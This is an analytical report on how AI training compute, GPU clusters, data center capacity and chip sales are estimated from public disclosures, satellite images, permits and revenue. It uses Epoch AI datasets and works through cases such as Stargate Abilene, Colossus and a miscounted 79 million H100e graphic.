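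A single large training run can also produce several products with different names, so two careful counts of the same products can differ without either being wrong. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model in its projections, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* takes a different approach to the European Union's AI Act. The lab plans to count OpenAI's Luna and Sol as separate models even if one is the base for the other, because it considers both capable enough to pose systemic risks.

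### How much developers still disclose

Even developers of open-weight models often leave out basic facts about training. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, as of early May 2026. They searched each model's description page and any linked research paper or code for signs of the chips used in training. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 (41%) of the 3,876 models in their results, and no sign of any training hardware for at least 40%.

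The true rate of disclosure may be lower than that, because the search treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips. Developers may mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. A hardware-based estimate of training compute also requires more than the type of chip, including the number of chips and the training time. Epoch's database has the type of chip for 32% of its entries, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%.

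Open-weight models are easier to track than closed ones. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch gives the training hardware for only 38% of the closed models on its notable list, and that even fewer developers of closed models report it themselves. Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most compute-intensive models. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

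The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on how much they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). The index covers much more than training, but computing resources are among the major gaps in disclosure. European law may lead companies to disclose more about their training data. On August 29, 2026, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

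Little is known about the training compute of 2026's closed frontier models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have been about 6.5 times as high by then. Either growth has slowed or developers have made larger runs that Epoch can't estimate. Developers now disclose less, which makes the second explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the first.

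Newer publications don't settle the question. The ten latest summaries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to November 18, 2026, include a capability score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but no training compute for any closed model from 2026. Estimating compute from that score would have the same problems as the benchmark method, with even fewer models of similar ability whose compute is disclosed to compare against.

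### Counting models above 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch AI counted 33 models above it in mid-2025. In late November 2026, the list still had 33 entries and did not include Grok 4, which Epoch itself estimates at 50 times the threshold. The count is therefore best quoted as a minimum for mid-2025.

Of the 33 entries, 25 have a compute figure. The list labels nine of these high-precision, 14 low-precision and two speculative. If these labels correspond to the database's error margins of 3, 10 and 31 times, five of the high-precision models and all 16 others could be below the threshold, a total of 21 out of 25. Only Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok-3 are clearly above it, and the low end of Grok-2's interval is exactly at the threshold. Even if every estimate were accurate to within a factor of three,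 13 of the 25 could still be below it.

The count is unlikely to be off by as many as 21, because most of the estimates are above the threshold by some margin and an error is as likely to be upward as downward. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 19 of the 25 models should be above the threshold, so the list would include about six too many. But Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. If these have an average chance of 27% of being above it, about six of them should be on the list, which would offset the six that shouldn't. The total is therefore more reliable than the classification of any one model near the threshold.

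Estimation errors can partly cancel out, but missing models can only lower the count. Epoch reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers more briefly and looked for lesser-known ones in benchmark rankings. This search could easily miss a large model that was trained inefficiently and scored badly.

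The number today is probably much higher. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Steady growth from 33 in mid-2025 to that range would give roughly 50 to 80 in late 2026. The count and the forecast may use different rules, so this interpolation is no substitute for a new search. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*), which could eventually help. But the Commission must also protect confidential business information, so the list need not reveal training compute.

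Missing figures distort the developers' shares even more than the total. All eight entries without a figure belong to OpenAI or Google:

| Developer | All 33 models | 25 with a figure | 9 high-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 (24%) | 4 (16%) | 0 |
| Google | 6 (18%) | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Anthropic | 5 (15%) | 5 (20%) | 0 |
| All others | 14 (42%) | 14 (56%) | 9 (100%) |

Dropping the blank entries moves Anthropic from third place to first. Keeping only the high-precision estimates removes all three companies. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024, when they had 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed it. Adding the unconfirmed models moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking.

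Missing figures generally understate the share of companies that keep their methods secret and overstate the share of those that publish them. This also affects comparisons between countries, because the leading American labs are now among the most secretive, while many Chinese developers publish their models' size and training data. It is therefore safer to quote a share with the blanks included, along with the date of the data and the rule for counting versions. For example, if OpenAI built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, which it hasn't confirmed, counting all three as one model would reduce its share from 8 of 33 (24%) to 6 of 31 (19%).

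## Listing GPU clusters from public reports

Gaps in coverage distort shares even more in GPU Clusters, which Epoch estimates covers only 10–20% of the capacity that existed in March 2025. People still use its figures, including in a 2026 graphic that shows ten countries with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

### From search results to entries

To build the dataset described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps. The searches returned over 20,000 websites. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the names and chip counts of any clusters mentioned, removed repeats, and checked the remaining candidates, about 2,500, by hand. They also used company announcements, reports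 on how developers trained particular models, and the Top500, a long-running list of the fastest scientific supercomputers.

To be listed, a cluster needed chips suited to AI work and, on the day it started, at least 1% of the peak performance of the leading known cluster. Once xAI's Colossus in Memphis had grown to 200,000 chips, the minimum was the equivalent of 2,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) replaces the 1% rule with a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100s for clusters that started after 2024. Epoch also includes planned clusters that it expects to qualify once they open.

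The Status field separates planned clusters from existing ones, where Epoch believes over 80% of the chips are available for use. The Certainty field ("Confirmed", "Likely" or "Unlikely") shows how sure Epoch is that a cluster exists, or will exist, roughly as described. A cluster marked as existing can still be in doubt. For example, Epoch marks an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200 chips as existing and likely, but adds that Oracle may only have been advertising the largest size it could build.

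An upgrade gets its own entry if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. Adding the two entries for Colossus, with 100,000 and 200,000 chips, would therefore give 300,000 chips when the cluster had only 200,000.

Owners reported the power needs of only about 15% of the clusters. For the others, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by their rated power, by an allowance for other computing equipment, and by the ratio of facility power to IT power. For a Meta cluster of 100,000 H100s that started in 2024, the calculation is:

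100,000 × 700 W × 1.82 × 1.12 ≈ 143 MW

The 2025 paper used an equipment allowance of 2.03, which would give 159 MW. Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between calculated and reported power, but clusters vary so much in size that the correlation can be high even if many estimates are far off. For El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, the formula gives 69 MW, about twice the reported 35 MW.

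### Growth, ownership and location

The dataset had 825 entries when Pilz and colleagues analyzed it. They removed planned clusters, probable duplicates, doubtful reports, and systems that were too small or might be spread over several sites. That left 470 clusters, 389 of which started operating in 2019 or later. They based the growth rates on 57 clusters, each among the ten fastest in the world when it started.

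| Leading clusters | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Extrapolated to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9-fold | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 300 MW | 9 GW |

At 2.5-fold a year, performance doubles about every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed about equally. The 90% interval for performance growth is narrow, at 2.4 to 2.7, but it doesn't account for clusters missing from the dataset. The cost figures are much rougher, with a 90% interval of about a factor of three either way.

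Companies owned less than 40% of the listed performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. In March 2025, clusters located in the United States provided about 75% of the total and those in China 15%, regardless of who owned them.

The American clusters had about five times the total 16-bit performance of the Chinese clusters. In H100e, their total was nearly eight times as large, at 850,000 compared with 110,000. This is probably because more of the Chinese clusters use chips without an 8-bit mode, which count for less in H100e. The European Union had 50,000 H100e.

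### How much the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues compared their data with four outside sources. Estimates of chip production, mostly from press reports, implied that the dataset included 9–12.5% of the AI chips made by the end of 2024. Reported holdings at eight large companies implied 14–16%. For China, an estimate by the market research firm IDC implied 10–20%, depending on the year.

They also looked for the clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for 12. Three of those clusters were in the dataset only because a report on the model had mentioned them, and another three were unconfirmed guesses. The test therefore provides independent support for only six of the 25.

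Epoch's later work on chip sales provides another check on the 10–20% estimate. If the total delivered grew 2.5-fold during 2025 to roughly 20 million H100e, it was about 8 million at the end of 2024. The American, Chinese and EU clusters in the paper add up to 1.01 million H100e, or about 13% of that.

Companies may keep quiet about their clusters so that competitors remain unsure of their capacity, and they gain little by announcing any but the largest. Nvidia and AMD benefit when customers publicize big purchases, but Google used its TPUs almost entirely in its own data centers and had less reason to advertise them. Chinese owners may also want to avoid attention from American regulators. Some clusters were missed even though they had been publicly reported, especially if the reports were in languages other than English or Chinese.

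### Why the growth rate is more reliable than the shares

The growth rate depends only on the largest clusters, which owners are most likely to announce. It can be right even if the actual largest cluster is always missing from the data, as long as the largest known cluster stays at the same fraction of its size. If the largest known cluster was the actual largest in 2019 but only half the size of the actual largest by 2025, true growth would have been about 2.8-fold a year, with performance doubling every eight months instead of nine.

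The starting year is a bigger concern. Several clusters from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these were the largest of their time. They think including them would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips.

Later data supports the paper's performance trend, which extrapolates to a leading cluster of 500,000 H100e in June 2026 and 1 million in June 2027. Epoch AI has since estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which it described as the largest known AI data center, has roughly 700,000 H100e. The site's power capacity of about 1.1 GW already exceeded the 1 GW the paper extrapolated for 2027.

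Shares are much more sensitive to gaps, because the dataset covers some companies far better than others:

| Company | Reported Nvidia chips, end of 2024 | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 (2024 only) | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

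The dataset lists about 19 times as many of these chips for Meta as for Google, but going by reported holdings, Meta had about twice as many. Counting Google's TPUs would narrow the gap further, but the dataset includes less than 4% of them. The dataset also overrepresents the H100 and H200, which make up about 69% of the listed chips but only 26–34% of estimated production. The search terms may have contributed a little, since they included the H100 but not Google's or Amazon's chips.

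Epoch AI nevertheless considers the overall distribution "broadly representative". Pilz and colleagues defend this claim only for sectors and countries, and decline to analyze shares by company or chip type. They argue that the shift to private ownership is too large to result from uneven coverage. They also argue that the IDC comparison supports the country shares, because coverage of China is similar to coverage overall.

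The argument that ownership has shifted toward private companies is strong. Changes in coverage alone could explain the shift only if the fraction of company capacity that the dataset covers had risen about eightfold relative to the fraction of public capacity it covers. Governments also tend to publish more than companies, so the true private share is probably above 80%.

The argument about countries supports their ranking better than it supports their exact percentages. If the dataset covered 20% of Chinese capacity and 10% of everyone else's, China's true share would be about 8%, and if those rates were reversed, it would be about 26%. The United States would be far ahead either way. The researchers found no reliable national total for any country except China, so they couldn't check the American share in the same way. The American share also depends heavily on a few large sites, and would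 fall from 75% to about 70% without Colossus.

Changes in coverage can also produce false trends. Between 2023 and 2024, the dataset's coverage of China rose from 10% to 20% of the IDC total, so Chinese performance grew 3.5-fold in the dataset, compared with 1.7-fold according to IDC. The researchers are also unsure whether China's share really reached about 40% in early 2022, as their data suggests.

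### The 79 million H100e that ten countries don't have

In a 2026 graphic credited to Epoch's data, the chart-sharing site Voronoi claimed that ten countries "collectively operate" 496 AI clusters with the computing power of 79 million H100s. That can't be right, because chips equivalent to only around 20 million H100s had been delivered worldwide by the end of 2025.

The numbers match those in an earlier ranking, TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*. TRG, an American data center company, used 746 entries from Epoch's dataset, and the ranking's ten country totals add up to 79.3 million H100e and 496 clusters. Combs (2025) reported the ranking as news in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds*.

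Planned clusters explain almost all of the total. The planned entries in Epoch's table, which appears to date from mid-2025, closely match TRG's figures:

| Country | TRG total, million H100e | Planned clusters, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |
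| China, UK, Finland and Germany | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 79.3 | 77.0 |

Two entries, at about 20 million H100e each, make up half the total. One is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030. The other is a rumored $200 billion Meta campus, which Epoch marked as "Unlikely".

Epoch didn't know which chips these sites would use, so it estimated their performance from their planned power. For sites several years away, it assumed that performance per watt would keep improving by 26% a year. The Abu Dhabi entry therefore has about 4,000 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 700 for Colossus. If it used the same chips as Colossus, the Abu Dhabi campus would have about 3.6 million H100e.

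TRG's total also counts parts of the Abu Dhabi campus more than once. The 5 GW entry covers the whole campus, but a 1 GW section and the first 200 MW of that section also have their own entries. Saudi Arabia's total similarly includes both a 1.5 GW campus and its 300 MW first phase.

Dividing H100e by the number of chips would have exposed the problem. TRG gives the Emirates 188,000 chips, which works out to more than 120 H100e per chip. In a 2025 graphic with the same country figures, Voronoi gave South Korea just over 20,000 chips, or about 250 H100e per chip. Nvidia's GB200, one of the fastest chips in the table, counts as only about 2.5 H100e. The ratios are impossibly high because the largest planned entries have an H100e estimate but no chip count.

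Epoch AI provides a field called "Include in Standard Analysis" that removes these entries. It is true only for clusters that meet all of these conditions:

- Status is "Existing" or "Decommissioned"
- Certainty is "Confirmed" or "Likely"
- "Single cluster?" is "Yes"
- Epoch hasn't marked the entry as excluded or as a possible duplicate

Measuring the capacity operating at the time of the data also requires removing decommissioned clusters and any entry with a value in "Superseded by", which marks clusters that have a later, upgraded entry. Epoch recommends its processed download, which leaves out low-certainty rumors, scattered sites and possible duplicates. TRG's 746 entries suggest that it used the raw file, since Epoch's field documentation describes only 482 records.

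Filtering makes a large difference in Pilz and colleagues' figures. The operating clusters they count in the United States, China and the European Union total about 1 million H100e, roughly one-eightieth of the number in the graphic. China moves from seventh place, behind India, to second, even though its total falls from 400,000 to 110,000 H100e. It falls partly because several large Chinese entries, whose names Epoch conceals, may combine more than one site.

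The filtered total is still only a minimum for early 2025, and filtering cannot bring the data up to date. The table still lists New Carlisle as a planned cluster with 400,000 Trainium2 chips. At Epoch's current conversion, that is about 260,000 H100e, well under half of Epoch's later estimate for the site. Other planned clusters may never have been built, such as one with 22,000 H100s that Inflection AI announced in 2023. Users need the AI Data Centers dataset to find out which planned sites are now operating.

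## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

The AI Data Centers hub gives each site a dated history, usually building by building, that separates running capacity from capacity that has only been announced. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts find a site, gather images and documents about it, and then estimate its IT power, computing capacity and cost. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient example because its eight buildings have the same estimated capacity, and both Crusoe, which built the campus, and Oracle, which owns the chips, have published figures to compare with the estimates.

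### Finding a site and dating its buildings

Epoch already had Abilene in its GPU Clusters dataset. It finds other sites through news, company announcements, social media and other databases. For example, it learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times report. Its analysts then searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. An AI data center can be distinguished from a warehouse by the cooling units around it or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

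Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are coarse but detailed enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to May 31, 2024. By September 26, 2025, Building 1 looked finished and had many cars parked neatly beside it, while Building 2 still had trucks and construction equipment around it. On September 30, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. OpenAI had said that Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June, and Epoch judged that three months was long enough to fill one building. Epoch therefore counts Building 1 as operational from September 26.

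Permits and other filings add details that images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air permit. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, though less often at the largest sites. Crusoe's application for the first two Abilene buildings also includes blueprints. Epoch took Building 2's operational date, December 24, 2025, from a Texas filing on the interior work and checked it against images.

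Epoch can count a building as operational too early. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed four of the eight Abilene buildings as operational. Oracle then posted on April 22, 2026 that 200 MW was running, which is enough for only two. Epoch now says Buildings 3 and 4 started operating on May 23, two months after they looked complete from above.

### From cooling units to power, chips and cost

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can use. Epoch estimates the capacity of one cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

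IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. At Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, Epoch counted 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each.

Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power of one building in Abilene, some from company reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Epoch's page for the site lists 103 MW of IT power per building, which Crusoe had reported. The ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.43, close to Epoch's default of 1.4 for companies other than hyperscalers.

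The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as its ordinary processors and memory. IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's GB200 design, which Oracle installed first at Abilene, the two multiply to about 1.74. Each B200 chip in that design is rated at about 1,200 W, so one building has room for:

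103,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 49,300 chips

Epoch's own count is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the dataset, adds 100,800 chips for each later pair of buildings, or 50,400 per building. That is exactly 700 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Each chip performs about 5.0 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives:

50,400 × (5.0 × 10^15) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 127,000 H100e

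The cost follows from the power at a flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power:

0.103 GW × $38 billion per GW ≈ $3.9 billion

Eight such buildings come to 824 MW, 1.02 million H100e and about $31 billion. The cost is based on a rate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Epoch AI uses the same rate for every site, so its estimates don't reflect what each owner actually paid. When the hub launched, Epoch gave a rate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by the IT overhead of 1.14 to put it on the same basis gives $38.6 billion, so the rate has barely changed.

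In September 2026, Oracle told investors that its customer had received six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW per building. Epoch had been using about 105 MW per building, which was 2% too high. The close match is weak evidence that analysts can estimate power from images, because Crusoe's figure was already public.

### Which step adds the most error

For a building estimated at 103 MW without any disclosures, Epoch's usual margin of a factor of 1.4 would give a range of 74 to 144 MW. Most of this error comes from the cooling model. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the model was nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, its estimates were 77% to 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number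 of chips. However, Epoch tuned the model partly on those reference values, so errors at new sites could be larger.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is one of the sites where Epoch's estimate of cooling capacity closely matched a permit. Epoch counted seven cooling towers at one building and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW. The permit gives their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. But an accurate cooling capacity isn't enough to determine the IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building, well under half of what seven such towers could cool. Spare towers or equipment other than AI chips could explain such a gap.

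Analysts can also mistake one kind of equipment for another. Epoch first took the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was unrealistic for its size. Analysts can't count cooling units at Amazon's New Carlisle site because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air and without external fans, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on permits, roof dates, chip efficiency and other reports.

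The factor of 1.4 applies only to IT power. Figures in H100e are more uncertain because they also depend on which chips are inside. If the owner hasn't disclosed the chips, Epoch looks up what that company was buying and assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and installation. For Omaha, it assumes a changing mix of four kinds of TPU. As a result, the first and third buildings both have 79 MW, but the first, which opened in 2024, counts as 40,000 H100e and the third, which opened in 2026, counts as 111,000.

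These assumptions can change long after a building opens. Epoch AI's estimate for the first two Omaha buildings together rose from 65,000 H100e in its June 2026 data to 88,000 now, while its figure for Abilene's first building stayed the same. In November, Epoch made a larger revision to its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China. It lowered the site's power by 1%, from 199 to 197 MW, but replaced most of the Huawei chips it had assumed with other models, including Nvidia's H20, and the total fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. For sites like these, the assumed chips can add more error to H100e estimates than the cooling model does.

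### What disclosure changes at the Colossus sites

xAI's owner, Elon Musk, published the number of chips at Colossus 1, the company's first Memphis data center. It has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, or 276,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the IT power at 340 MW. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, it announced more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, which fits. Without the disclosures, the range would be much wider. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch's calculations from the site's visible equipment gave about 200 to 500 MW.

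For Colossus 2, the best evidence is the S-1 filing that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, made before selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists a first cluster of 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW, and an expansion with at least 220,000 more and over 400 MW. Epoch takes compute power to mean the power of the servers and adds the IT overhead:

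(210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 ≈ 946 MW

The 946 MW that put Colossus 2 first in Epoch's September 2026 ranking is therefore SpaceX's own figure plus an overhead. Epoch used the images to check that the expansion had happened. In mid-June they showed enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Cleanview, another company that tracks data centers, reports on its page *Colossus 1 & 2* that it counted roughly 1,300 MW of generating capacity in images from May. At a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.4, that would support about 930 MW of IT power. All three estimates are slightly below 946 MW but well within the usual error.

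The estimates don't support a ranking as close as the one in September, when Epoch AI put New Carlisle at 910 MW, 4% behind Colossus 2. By Epoch's estimates, New Carlisle took the lead in October with 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2 regained it at the end of November with 1,246 MW.

Some company statements deserve less trust than the filing, which exposes SpaceX to legal action if it misleads investors. On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* contrasted this with satellite evidence that the site had only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch's current figure for that date is 239 MW of IT power, or about 335 MW for the whole facility.

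The Federation of American Scientists found a similar problem at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations. The steel was still nearing completion in August.

### Five forecasts of one gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that five American sites would probably reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. We can check those predictions against its later record. The site pages mostly give IT power, so the facility figures below are IT power multiplied by 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, by 1.4 for Colossus 2, and by 1.43 for Abilene.

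| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power on that date | Facility power on that date | When it reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 MW | 0.75 GW | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 239 MW | 0.33 GW | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 321 MW | 0.39 GW | Not reached |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 368 MW | 0.44 GW | Projected for July 2027 |
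| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 412 MW | 0.59 GW | November 2026 |

Two of the five sites reached 1 GW by July, and none did so in the month Epoch had forecast. The date for Abilene is an estimate. Epoch judged that Building 8 looked in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025, and assumed that it would also open seven months later. But Epoch now dates Building 3's opening to late May, which makes the wait eight months and would move Building 8's opening to late November.

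Epoch AI had called Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville, Georgia, "borderline 1 GW". Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site at 636 MW of IT power since June 2026, or about 0.76 GW in total, and projects no further growth.

All five errors are in the same direction. Epoch AI describes the milestones on its chart of construction speeds as the earliest point at which it expects a site to reach a threshold, which partly explains the pattern. It makes sense to treat its forecasts for unfinished buildings the same way and to allow for several months of delay.

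Larger, longer-range projections have also slipped. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for the Wisconsin site by late 2027, with a warning that this estimate was more speculative than others. Epoch AI now expects 2,263 MW of IT power there in the second quarter of 2028, or roughly 2.7 GW for the whole facility. A forecast of computing capacity was much more accurate. Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, and by the end of November it ranked first with 1.475 million.

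### When a finished building isn't running

Epoch's largest error was at Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, where it misjudged when buildings had started running. Meta put many of the site's chips in weatherproof tents. In its June 2026 data, Epoch listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center from May 28, with 760,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for the same date. The old figure was 1.8 times the new one, a bigger error than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch quotes for power estimates.

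Several of the tents looked complete from above but had no power yet, which ordinary satellite photographs would not have shown. On August 31, the company RAAD flew a drone with an infrared camera over a group of six tents and found heat coming from the roof vents of only four. About 69% of the turbine capacity at the adjacent gas plant was running, which matches four tents out of six. Another set of tents to the north did not yet have its own power plants.

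In a report, the Federation of American Scientists criticizes Epoch for not detailing how to analyze satellite images, though Epoch does publish its overall method. The report's author had worked on Epoch's data center hub, including its image annotations, and so knows the process. The report includes a guide to identifying equipment and eight stages for tracking construction, from site clearing to commissioning.

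Epoch's current method page explains how to recognize chillers, generators and substations, and which images to use for each purpose, but it has no general procedure for deciding when a building is running. At New Carlisle, Epoch's rule of thumb is that a building starts running five months after its roof is complete, while its notes for the first two Omaha buildings mention six and eight months. Elsewhere it looks at parked cars or leftover construction equipment. The site pages usually give the reason for each date, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is.

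The Federation of American Scientists also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that analysts can't easily determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images. The hub's record supports their claim about the number and type of chips, but power capacity has proved easier to estimate, provided the cooling equipment is visible and analysts have identified it correctly.

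### What the hub covers and misses

The hub's coverage of the world's AI computing capacity grew from about 15% at its launch to 44% in September 2026, when it had 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The current estimate is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Others are in China, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Portugal.

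Epoch deliberately leaves out some data centers. It focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It includes planned sites only if construction has started and they are likely to be finished, which excludes the kind of distant or rumored project that inflated the totals drawn from GPU Clusters.

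Epoch misses other sites because nobody has connected them to AI. A data center below 100 MW attracts little press coverage and may occupy an ordinary building in a city, yet many such sites could add up to a lot of capacity. Even a large site can be hard to recognize if its cooling equipment isn't visible from above. A standard Amazon building, for example, has no visible fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch also depends on local governments to put permits online, and many don't, especially outside the United States.

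Leasing hides which company uses a site. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) used records to place Microsoft's Fairwater facility inside a 615-acre campus that another company, QTS, developed. Two more buildings are going up there, and Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. Some of the largest sites have no named user. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia ranked fifth in the world by IT power in a late November version of Epoch AI's list, at 473 MW, but the owner and user of its chips are both blank in Epoch's June data.

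Companies can also hold land under another name. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, reports that the legal owner of Meta's 740 acres in New Albany is Sidecat, LLC. A search of the county's land records for "Meta" could miss one of the largest AI data centers in the world. Analysts who notice the buildings can still add a site with a hidden tenant or owner to the hub, but its computing capacity may then be missing from the controlling company's total.

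## Estimating how many Nvidia and AMD chips have been sold

Epoch AI starts its Nvidia and AMD estimates from revenue because a chip maker's accounts cover every chip it sells, wherever the chip ends up, while satellite images only help with data centers that someone has found. It splits the revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price.

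### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter, split into Compute, which includes the chips, and Networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Compute also includes software and cloud rentals, but these brought in only about $2 billion of Compute's roughly $100 billion in revenue in 2024. Epoch assumes that 95–99% of Compute revenue comes from hardware.

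| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | February 2022 – January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion (Epoch's estimate) |
| 2024 | February 2023 – January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 – January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters | February – October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

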